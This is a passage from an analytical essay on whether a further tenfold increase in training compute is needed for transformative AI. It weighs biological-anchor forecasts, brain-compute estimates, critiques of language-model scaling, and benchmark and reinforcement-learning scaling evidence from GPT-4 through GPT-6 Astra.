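The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method soon after Cotra's report came out. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that he thought forecasters should not use biological anchors at all, and that he considered unpredictable changes of method more realistic than steady algorithmic progress. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at any price, but by 1920 many people could. If AI research produces a similar change, the threshold could suddenly fall below 10^27, making larger runs unnecessary.

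Alexander replied in 2026 that no such change had occurred and that the scaling laws had mostly held. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a response on LessWrong, counts letting models reason for longer before they answer as such a change, though Alexander dismissed it. The response credits this technique with much of the recent acceleration, since GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, far less than the usual increase between generations. A commenter defended Cotra by arguing that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long. OpenAI's return to a record-sized run for GPT-6 fits the commenter's view better, although a company may enlarge its training runs because they help, even if other methods would also work.

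The same response also objects to averaging the anchors. A chain of five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, typically produces an error of less than a factor of five, because some of the mistakes cancel. They can't be relied on to cancel when a guess has no connection to the thing it is meant to measure. The response's example is the evolution anchor, which Cotra calculated by multiplying 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^25 operations per second. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for most of those operations, and it is hard to see why their number should determine how much compute it takes to train an AI.

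Other critics think the evolution anchor is too low because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. A reply to *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using one graphics card to simulate the surroundings of each of 10 billion human-sized creatures. At 5×10^14 operations per second each, the cards would increase Cotra's total by only half.

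This dispute hardly matters for the next tenfold increase, since removing the evolution anchor from the rough calculation above raises the chance only from 6.6 to 7.4 per cent. The more serious objection is that if one anchor is arbitrary, others may be too, and the medium-horizon anchor alone has 30 per cent of the weight.

#### What the report misjudged

Cotra forecast AGI in the 2050s, a date that Astral Codex Ten no longer considers plausible. She came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at about 30 per cent a year when the later estimate was 200 per cent. This is the main reason she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year when it grew 10.7-fold.

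Cotra had relied mostly on an image recognition study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous model from 2012, had halved every 16 months, or fallen 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not measure their progress toward a model that did not exist yet. She warned readers that she had studied efficiency gains less than any other part of her model. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on old, easy ones.

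John Crox, who reviewed a 2023 update of the model, put Epoch's growth rates into it, and the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound. But the correction changes how fast developers approach the threshold and doesn't test where the threshold is. The 2030 date's agreement with current opinion is weak evidence for the anchors, because nobody can check them until someone builds transformative AI.

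A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure decided the result, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other input if she had got algorithmic progress right. Alexander answers that she had only one usable study, so she had little room to adjust the figure for algorithmic progress. The commenter points out that in 2022, when Cotra shortened her forecast to 2040, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. This shows that someone with reasonable views could have obtained quite different answers from the same model, though it does not show bias.

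### The record of larger runs

The other main argument for necessity relies on the record of past models rather than on biology. OpenAI's models up to GPT-4 each used far more training compute than the last and had new abilities. Astra, which Axios reports is OpenAI's largest run so far, fits the pattern. If every comparable advance so far has come with a larger run, it seems reasonable to expect the same of transformative AI.

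GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 complicate this argument. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 then outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had found it could improve its models with less compute in the later stages of training, and that it was in a hurry to release a product. Epoch AI also predicted, correctly, that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Even so, GPT-5 shows that a better model does not always need a larger run, and companies usually improve their data and algorithms as they add compute.

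#### Nesov's argument about untested compute

Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, thinks people drew conclusions from GPT-4.5 far too early. In 2025 he argued that the newest models had used only three to five times as much compute as their predecessors. Hardware that companies could build by 2028 would allow training runs about 2,000 times larger than GPT-4's. On a logarithmic scale, a three- to fivefold increase covers between a seventh and a fifth of that 2,000-fold range. Each increase may therefore look disappointing even though several together make a large difference.

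He also thought companies had not yet made full use of the compute they already had. GPT-4.5 was probably about the right size for its training budget, but OpenAI had not released a version trained to reason at length. Models with this training, such as OpenAI's o3, probably started from smaller networks. Part of the reason was that a standard eight-chip Nvidia server held 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, too little to run the largest models efficiently. The 72-chip racks that replaced it hold almost 14 terabytes. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he expected that companies without large numbers of Google's chips, such as OpenAI, might have to wait until 2029 to offer all their users models as large as 2026's training compute allows.

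Astra is a partial test of this argument. It combined a very large run with extensive reinforcement learning and did far better than GPT-4.5, which supports Nesov's suspicion that GPT-4.5 disappointed because its training was incomplete. But OpenAI expanded several things at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from size. Astra also used only about twice as much compute as Grok 4, so comparing the two is even less informative than the comparisons Nesov complained about.

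The comparison with GPT-4 is more useful. Astra's training compute was about 45 times GPT-4's, so developers have now covered half of Nesov's 2,000-fold increase on a logarithmic scale. The first half has produced a model that OpenAI's president calls AGI, but not yet an economic transformation. The second half, which includes all of the next tenfold step, is untested.

Nesov expects moderate gains from further scaling. He projects a run of 2×10^28 FLOP in 2028 and guesses that the resulting model will surpass Anthropic's Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 surpasses Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1, which are less than a year older. A further elevenfold increase by 2031 would bring perhaps two-thirds as much improvement, because developers will be short of new text. He also says that an algorithmic advance could overturn these projections at any time. His argument is a good reply to people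 who say that scaling has already failed, but it gives no reason to place the threshold above 10^27 FLOP.

### Requirements beyond training compute

A larger training run may be necessary but far from sufficient. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) consider AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that companies have deployed on a large scale. They put its probability at 0.4 per cent, the product of the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones succeeding. They give 60 per cent to inventing the algorithms, 40 per cent to finding a way for AI to learn faster than people, 16 per cent to running costs below $25 an hour, 60 per cent to cheap and capable robots, and 46 per cent to building enough chips and power plants. The other five steps are avoiding derailment by regulation, deliberate delay, war, pandemics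 and economic depression, which together have a 38 per cent chance.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying almost any ten probabilities gives a small number. They defend their result by saying that each step is necessary and that they accounted for how success at one step affects the next. Their definition is also much stricter than the usual one for transformative AI, which does not require robots, but dropping that requirement raises the total only to 0.7 per cent. The running cost lowers the total more than any other step.

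That step depends on how much computation the brain performs, the same quantity Cotra used. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, at least 100,000 times her central estimate. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17. The choice greatly affects the compute threshold because, in Cotra's formula, a model that performs more operations also has more parameters and needs more data. If F were 10^20 instead of 10^16, the short-horizon median with 2026 algorithms would rise from 10^28 to about 10^35 FLOP, and the next tenfold increase in training compute would make almost no difference.

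Nesov estimates that today's largest models use about 1.3 trillion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter and five tokens per second, roughly human reading speed, such a model performs about 10^13 operations per subjective second, a thousandth of Cotra's figure. That is evidently enough for a good deal of professional programming. But with F = 10^13, the same formula gives a short-horizon median of about 4×10^22 FLOP, which developers passed years ago without producing transformative AI. Either the remaining abilities need a much larger model or much longer horizons, and therefore more compute, or the formula omits something that compute does not supply.

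## The case that compute is not what is missing

Some researchers think developers already have enough training compute for transformative AI, but they disagree about why it has not arrived. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects a new learning method to reach human ability with a tiny fraction of Astra's compute. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of language models, think present methods will fall short however large the training run is. Others think models of Astra's size are already capable enough, or will be once companies train and use them better.

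People often conflate these positions, but they have different implications for the next tenfold increase in compute. If Byrnes is right, the compute threshold will drop far below 10^27 FLOP as soon as someone finds the method. If LeCun and Marcus are right, no amount of compute will be enough with present methods, but whatever replaces them might still need 10^28 FLOP or more. If Astra's class of model is good enough, developers have already passed the threshold.

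### A human lifetime of computation

The brain is the main reason to think that a much cheaper method exists. Suppose it performs about 10^15 operations per second, Cotra's central estimate, and a person learns for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That is a thousandth of the largest training run of 2026. Astra's training hardware, at the estimated speed of 10^20 FLOP per second given earlier, would do that much arithmetic in less than three hours.

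The number of seconds is fairly certain, but the number of operations is not. Joe Carlsmith's report on the question estimates it from the synapses, the connections between brain cells, in a calculation that Byrnes summarises in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each of which passes on a signal every one to ten seconds. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

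Byrnes prefers the lower part of that range. He traces the figure of 10^15 synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and some generous rounding, and he thinks one operation per signal is enough. He also expects programmers to reduce the compute needed by perhaps another factor of 100 by writing the brain's learning method directly for computer chips instead of simulating its cells. He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which takes a few steps if done directly but vastly longer if the laptop simulates every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He therefore calls 10^14 FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound.

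| Estimate of the brain's speed | FLOP per second | FLOP in 10^9 seconds | Compared with a run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10^14 | 10^23 | 1/10,000 |
| Cotra (central estimate) | 10^15 | 10^24 | 1/1,000 |
| Carlsmith (range) | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^22 to 10^26 | 1/100,000 to 1/10 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^20 to 10^21 | 10^29 to 10^30 | 100 to 1,000 times as much |

Some critics doubt that ordinary chips could match the brain with so little compute. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that GPUs reach their advertised speeds only when they multiply dense blocks of numbers, but most possible connections between brain cells do not exist. A GPU would spend most of its operations on zeros, so the commenter puts the real requirement at about 10^17 FLOP per second. Byrnes replies that programmers do not need to give each brain cell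 a counterpart on the chip. Even at the commenter's rate, a human lifetime would take 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of Astra's total. Only an estimate as high as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' would mean that a lifetime takes more compute than today's largest training run.

#### Cannell's comparison of brains and networks

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the brain and AI hardware, extended this comparison to animals in 2022. He multiplied the computing speed of each brain or network by the time it spent learning, and argued that this total predicts ability better than any other simple measure. He estimated the total at 10^17 operations for a honeybee's brain and 5×10^17 for the image recognition model AlexNet. His estimates were 2×10^22 for a raven's brain, 3×10^23 for GPT-3 and 10^25 for a human brain. Extrapolating the growth in training compute, he expected AI to become roughly as capable as people between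 2026 and 2032.

Cannell and Byrnes both think brain-level AI is affordable, but for nearly opposite reasons. Cannell considers the human brain a standard primate brain that grew larger and learned for longer, and he thinks language then gave each person access to what earlier generations had learned. He expects AI to need some new algorithms too, but he considers hardware the scarcer resource and thinks there has been enough of it only recently.

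Astra's training compute is about 100 times Cannell's figure for a person. If total learning compute alone determined ability, Astra would be far more capable than any human at nearly everything, but it is not. Cannell limited his claim to systems with sufficiently flexible and efficient designs, so Astra's weaknesses do not refute him. But they do mean his comparison shows only that compute no longer rules out human-level AI. The pattern he found also leaves much room for judgement, because it is hard to rank a bee against an image classifier.

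### Byrnes's argument for a new method

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a nearly uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the small human genome, and it changed little between the ancestors humans share with chimpanzees and modern people. Yet this design let people learn to farm, do science and build rockets, although evolution never selected for any of these. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that can do what the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful learning method that nobody has discovered yet.

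Byrnes guesses that this method could train a human-level AI on something like a single gaming GPU. He also says it would take a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2×10^25 FLOP, so this comes to 2×10^22, or 1/50,000 of Astra's total. The two statements don't quite agree, because 2×10^22 FLOP would take more than seven years at the speed he gives for the GPU, 8.3×10^13 FLOP per second, while he suggests that training might take many months. He expects researchers to use at least ten H100s in practice. At full speed, ten would finish in a little over three weeks, close to the couple of weeks he predicts.

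Byrnes thinks a method this valuable could still be undiscovered, although one might expect someone to have found it by now. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but notes that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproven despite a $1 million prize, and it may still turn out to have a short proof. In June 2025 Byrnes thought the new method would probably take 5 to 25 years to arrive, and he stressed that nobody knows.

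#### What evolution and childhood contribute

The lifetime calculation assumes that a person starts learning from nothing at birth, which leaves out what evolution contributed. This is partly why Cotra multiplied her lifetime estimate by about 1,000. Byrnes's point about the genome is a good reply to the idea that people are born with a large store of knowledge, but a weaker reply to the idea that evolution had to search for a very long time to find the right design. As his own example of the Riemann hypothesis suggests, a short answer can be hard to find, and researchers will need time and experiments to find the right design even if the final training run takes little compute.

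*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, raises a different objection. It argues that most comparisons in which people seem to need far less data than AI systems are unfair, because people bring years of earlier learning to each new task. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours already knows how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The gaps in such comparisons can be large. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, whereas a large language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, studied about 18 years of human games and then played itself for 13,300 years before it reached the top league.

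The post's best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues. They hid the cues that players rely on in a simple platform game, for example by drawing ladders, keys and monsters as plain blocks. When they masked the main visual cues together, players took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of less than two. This shows how much people depend on prior knowledge. But much of that knowledge comes from childhood, which the lifetime calculation already includes. So only the part that evolution supplied should raise the total.

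A more important point in the post is that learning from less data usually takes more computation. A system can compensate for scarce experience by replaying it many times, simulating what would have happened if it had acted differently, or using a much larger network. Suppose the brain is equivalent to a network with 10^14 parameters, one per synapse, and childhood provides 10 trillion tokens' worth of sensory input. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token then gives 6×10^27 FLOP, six times Astra's total. A network that used only a few of its parameters at a time would need less, but on these assumptions the next tenfold increase in compute could matter a great deal.

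Byrnes accepts that this account is coherent, but he doesn't believe it. He argues that the volume of sensory data can't be what makes people capable, because more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet people who are blind from birth are just as intelligent as anyone else. He also says that his estimate depends mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain performs, not on how little data people need.

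His argument about driving is stronger. He says no existing general-purpose method could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. The post replies that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could probably learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It gives this a 60 per cent chance and estimates that the system would need over 1,000 times the memory of the computers in today's Teslas. Nobody has tried this, and two years is still far more than 30 hours.

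#### The first version of a new method

Even if Byrnes is right about the final method, its first useful version may need a lot of compute. A long comment on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that researchers will probably discover an incomplete version first and run it on very large clusters to make up for its defects. That version might, for example, need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match the best experts. If a lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, that is 10^27 FLOP, the size of today's largest training run. A version ten times less efficient would need the next tenfold increase. The comment adds that companies could combine the new method with language models, which would spread its effects over a longer period.

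The commenter also uses the history of Go to question how quickly a new method would pass from human to superhuman ability. Judging from the training of DeepMind's Go programs, going from the level of a skilled amateur to well beyond that of the best human player would take roughly 30 to 300 times more compute.

Byrnes expects that getting from a new method that first looks impressive to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. He says that people who expect slower progress must name the obstacle, and he can't see one. He adds that once researchers understand the brain's method in outline, they will have 100,000 neuroscience papers to help with the details.

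The commenter's scenario is nevertheless close to one Byrnes took seriously. In 2023 he asked what the most likely explanation would be if his hardware estimate turned out to be at least 1,000 times too low. His top answer was that researchers would miss an important principle of the brain and make up for it with brute force.

There is no direct evidence for either view, because nobody has demonstrated a method with anything like the brain's efficiency. The comparison with the brain is a good reason to think such a method is possible, but not a reason to expect one before developers can do a training run of 10^28 FLOP.

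### Whether present methods can succeed at any scale

Byrnes also makes the stronger claim that language models will never become AGI, with or without RL, images or better tools. He argues that they get most of their ability from imitating human text, so they improve quickly until they approach the limits of existing human knowledge and then have no clear way past them. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, but a language model trained on no grammatical text would not. Byrnes returned to this subject in 2026 in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. A commenter replied that models get their basic concepts from pretraining but that RL then reshapes those concepts to varying degrees.

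The limit Byrnes describes applies to pure imitation. Reinforcement learning offers a way past it wherever a computer can check the answer, so his argument is more convincing about running a company than about mathematics or programming.

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. He also thinks that predicting the next token is a poor basis for planning. In his view, a system that acts sensibly needs a "world model" to predict the consequences of its actions before choosing one, and he wants to train such models on video and interaction. Byrnes's point about people blind from birth counts against the argument about data but not the one about planning.

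Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that language models are unreliable because they learn statistical patterns without forming a stable, explicit record of which things exist and what is true of them. He thinks this is why they invent facts and make strange mistakes on problems that differ from their training data. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to explicit facts.

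#### The record of past predictions

Several predictions of this kind have held up poorly as models have grown. In early 2022, LeCun said that no amount of training on text would teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could correctly say what happens to the object. In March 2022, Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-4 came out a year later and was a large improvement on its predecessors.

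These cases are good evidence against confident claims that a particular skill is out of reach. They are weaker evidence that the remaining obstacles will be overcome in the same way, or that compute was responsible for the progress. Developers were also improving their data and training methods. Marcus replies that the kinds of error he described persist even when models get his old examples right. He also sees language models' growing use of ordinary computer programs as support for his hybrid approach. LeCun can point out that robots still lack the practical competence of a cat.

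Ilya Sutskever makes a more moderate claim, which allows for further gains from larger models and so is harder to dismiss as a failed prediction. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, helped make the original case for scaling, and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025, he told Patel that the field had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference but would not transform everything. The central problem, in his view, is that models generalise far worse than people, so they can perform brilliantly on tests and still make basic mistakes in ordinary use.

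Sutskever's view is consistent with much of the evidence on both sides, including Astra's improvement on smaller models and the failures that remain. It is less precise than the other views because it is compatible with almost any moderate gain from the next tenfold increase in compute.

Byrnes offers a clearer test. By his definition, an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He expects that language models will never do this. A model trained with 10^28 FLOP would prove him wrong if it succeeded, but if it failed, people who believe in scaling could still say that the task needs somewhat more compute.

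Sceptics of present methods may still think compute is useful. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that someone could invent the missing method at any time, and that companies could then apply it at the largest scale within a year, much as they did in 2025 with RL on problems whose answers a computer can check. Larger data centres might then be useful for a method that did not exist when companies ordered them.

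### Whether today's models are already enough

The most direct challenge to the need for more compute is the claim that AGI is already here, which Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang both made after Astra's release. Both men's companies benefit commercially from that belief, and neither claim uses a universally accepted standard. The claims are premature by Byrnes's definition, since no AI system has built a billion-dollar company by itself. In 2025, he predicted that AI companies would use "AGI" so loosely that it would become marketing language.

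Tom's Hardware judged Astra capable but found many of the usual weaknesses of language models. The benchmark results do not settle the argument either. Astra scored 99 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's report and 62.7 per cent in the like-for-like test. A sceptic can take the lower score as a sign that Astra handles new situations less well than OpenAI suggests. Someone who thinks present models are sufficient can reply that the same trained model did much better under different conditions, without more training compute, and that most users have not yet found the best conditions for their own work.

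This reply is more plausible because something similar has happened before. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run, and programmers began to delegate whole projects to AI agents within a couple of months of a single model's release. If better training and tools can produce another improvement that large in a model of Astra's size, its 10^27 FLOP may be enough for a transformative system. Such a model might also speed up AI research and so find better algorithms that people have missed.

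The main difficulty is getting from a capable model to a changed economy. Tom's Hardware considers cost and accessibility the biggest factors in widespread use. People who see AI as a normal technology expect engineers to spend years adapting it to each industry, but many AI researchers expect AI systems to take over that work. Byrnes thinks a true AGI would need no such adaptation, because it could learn a new job by itself, as a person does. By that standard, the amount of adaptation companies still have to do suggests that today's models lack something important.

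It is hard to test whether present models would be enough, because developers keep replacing them. Transforming industry with Astra might take decades of gradual adoption, but companies will probably have switched to larger models long before then. If the economy is eventually transformed, it will be hard to tell whether the larger models were necessary or whether Astra would have been enough given more time.

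## What each tenfold increase in training compute has bought so far

Developers have now trained several models with roughly ten times the compute of an earlier one, and the results are the best available evidence about what the next tenfold increase would bring. Larger pretraining runs have kept improving models. Since 2024, however, some of the biggest improvements have come from models trained with less compute than their rivals, because developers found that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could improve models with less training compute than larger pretraining runs.

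Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can rank models from across these years even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on the index and GPT-5 has 150. A point has no meaning outside the index, and the index covers only what benchmarks test.

| Model | Release | Training compute compared with GPT-4 | Index score (90% interval) |
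|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 | 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 10 times | 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4) |
| o3 | April 2025 | less than 3 times | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 24 times | 146.9 (145.3 to 148.5) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 45 times | above 162.5 |

Astra's entry is a minimum. Epoch AI's trend uses scores up to 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release. At that point Claude Fable 5 held the record of 162.5 points, which Astra then beat.

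Training compute is unlikely to explain all of the index's rise of at least 36 points from GPT-4 to Astra. If it did, each tenfold increase would have added at least 22 points. But of the models in between, Grok 4 used at least eight times as much training compute as o3, and their scores are practically equal.

### GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of pretraining alone. OpenAI trained it with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute but without the reasoning training used for o1 and o3. It scored 11.4 points higher than GPT-4, though given the two models' intervals, the difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 19 points. OpenAI also had two years between releases to improve its data and methods, so part of the gain probably did not come from scale.

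Many users were still disappointed, and OpenAI announced GPT-4.5's withdrawal about six weeks after its release. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, attributes the disappointment to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. People had compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, but they compared GPT-4.5 with the improved GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a reasoning model that did better at a fiftieth of the price.

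To isolate the effect of pretraining, tmychow used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months of each other, so their training methods should have been similar. tmychow fitted a trend relating their pretraining compute to their benchmark scores and extended it to GPT-4.5, which scored on or above the trend. A reader objected that the training done after pretraining had become more effective and perhaps more focused on these benchmarks. Ruling this out would require scores for the raw pretrained networks, which outsiders don't have.

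Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, thinks GPT-4.5's prediction error may well have fallen just as the scaling laws predict, but he doubts that this fall was as useful as earlier ones. GPT-4 had probably already learned from most of the world's books, and adding more internet comments may not teach a model much. He compares this to training a model on Wikipedia and endless nursery rhymes. Such a model would keep getting better at predicting nursery rhymes without becoming more useful.

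A critic replied that GPT-4.5 had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, and that OpenAI changed direction because RL offered gains for less compute, not because pretraining had stopped working. The 11-point gain on the index is substantial and supports the critic's view. But other developers soon matched it with much less compute. Nesov estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, another model without long reasoning, with about 3×10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of GPT-4.5's compute or less. Kimi K2 came out less than five months after GPT-4.5 and scored 140.6 on the index.

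### Why GPT-5 did better with less compute

GPT-5 gained another 12.4 points over GPT-4.5, probably with a smaller training run. Epoch AI attributes this to how little compute developers had been using for the later stages of training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for all later training. New methods for training models to reason then made tripling the compute for later training at least as useful as tripling the compute for pretraining.

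Epoch AI estimates that these methods allowed developers to cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

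OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, experiment compute and training data. A large model also takes longer to run through the practice tasks that RL requires. GPT-5's success is therefore only weak evidence that more pretraining would have been useless, though it is good evidence that OpenAI had a cheaper way to improve its models in 2025.

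That opportunity was temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that later-stage compute is growing tenfold every four months, which would soon make it as large as pretraining compute. Once the two are similar in size, a developer can no longer multiply either one without greatly enlarging the whole run. People who cite GPT-5 as proof that AI can advance without more compute are relying on a method that developers have largely used up.

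The comparison also depends on what counts as training compute. If a company uses a large model to generate training material for a smaller one, the smaller model benefits from compute that isn't included in its total. Epoch AI considers this possible in general, and leaving out that compute would make efficient models seem to need less than they do.

### What Astra's larger run added

Astra combined OpenAI's largest training run so far with several other changes. OpenAI told Axios that it was the company's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which a main agent gives parts of a hard task to other agents, which try alternatives and check results in parallel. The newsletter Latent Space calls the model "lightly looped", which would mean that it passes intermediate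 results through some layers more than once before producing a token.

OpenAI also started from better methods than it had with GPT-5. Greg Brockman described GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as a newly pretrained base with "maybe two years' worth of research" in it, according to *GPT 6*, an online collection of statements about OpenAI's models. By July, before OpenAI had released anything from its record run, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 161.1 on the index, 11 points above GPT-5.

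Astra's further gains over Sol were uneven. In OpenAI's own tables, the score on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing tasks, rose from 22.4 to 64.6 per cent, and the score on AutomationBench, which covers office workflows, from 18.1 to 41.4 per cent. But the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose only from 72.7 to 74.1 per cent, and on LifeSciBench, a biology test, from 59.9 to 60.3. On a version of the Intelligence Index, a broad composite score from the company Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 0.3 points higher than Sol and remained behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

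A general improvement from scale should raise most scores that are not already near their maximum. LifeSciBench scores hardly rose, though they had plenty of room to improve. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", which probably explains some of the largest gains better than the size of the run does. The effects of targeted training and scale are hard to separate even in principle, because larger pretrained models seem to benefit more from RL. tmychow cites evidence for this from open-source projects, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that earlier models "weren't smart enough" for training on human feedback to work well. Subtracting the contribution of RL would therefore also subtract gains that the larger pretraining run had made possible.

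### How far reinforcement learning scales

RL raised scores quickly at first. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained network as its V3 model. V3 scored 133.1 on the Epoch index in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later. Across the industry, the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training and by 14 points a year among models with it.

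Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns against crediting RL alone for the speed-up, because developers also increased inference compute and the amount of written reasoning within the same few months. Progress accelerated on three of four measures, all weighted towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. It did not accelerate on the fourth, which uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model has five attempts and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results for comparison.

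#### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One showed the score rising with RL compute and the other with inference compute. OpenAI left out the numbers on the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell from the spacing that each covered a factor of about 100.

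A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. Both lines were nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, and the RL line was about half as steep. Ord concluded that going from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. The two RL scores alone suggest a figure closer to 4,000, but a later chart for o3 supports his estimate, showing a rise from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase.

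Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times more RL compute helps about as much as letting a model reason three times as long. He thinks RL scales poorly because it provides little information. A model may write thousands of tokens and receive one score at the end. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Scaling up RL took little extra compute while RL was a small part of training. If RL accounts for 1 per cent of a model's training compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only about 9 per cent. But xAI's presentation of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's RL had used about as much compute as its pretraining. At that ratio, a tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times larger.

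If a model's compute is split evenly between pretraining and RL, and its developer makes the next run ten times larger by adding only RL, RL compute grows 19-fold. By Ord's rule, this is worth about as much as letting the old model reason for 4.4 times as long, or roughly 20 percentage points on a test like AIME if the model starts near the middle of the score range. That gain would be useful, but small for ten times the compute.

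#### Objections to Ord's estimate

Ord had little data. The training curves come from one company and one type of mathematics problem, and developers usually keep such curves secret. Without an agreed scaling formula for RL, nobody knows whether the slope is the same for programming or office work.

Nesov suspects that the early reasoning models started from undersized networks. If he is right, and larger networks learn more from each RL task, the slope for o1 underestimates what RL can do after a run like Astra's. Another commenter pointed out in 2025 that nobody had published the best ratio of pretraining to RL. It could be 40 to 1 or 1 to 10, and the value of additional RL depends on that ratio.

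Ord's method may also understate the benefit of RL. He separates the benefit of longer reasoning from the benefit of RL, but models could make little use of long reasoning until they were trained with RL. He recognises this and thinks enabling long reasoning may turn out to be RL's most important contribution. If that contribution is counted as a result of training, RL's record is much more impressive than the slope suggests.

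Progress since Ord's analysis doesn't settle the matter. The index rose at a steady 14 points a year until June 2026, with no sign that gains from RL were running out. But Ord expected appreciable slowing only from 2027, because he thought developers still had one or two cheap increases left. He also observed that the leading models used only about twice GPT-4's training compute, but that part of his case is now out of date because OpenAI has gone far beyond that level with Astra.

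### Gains from longer reasoning

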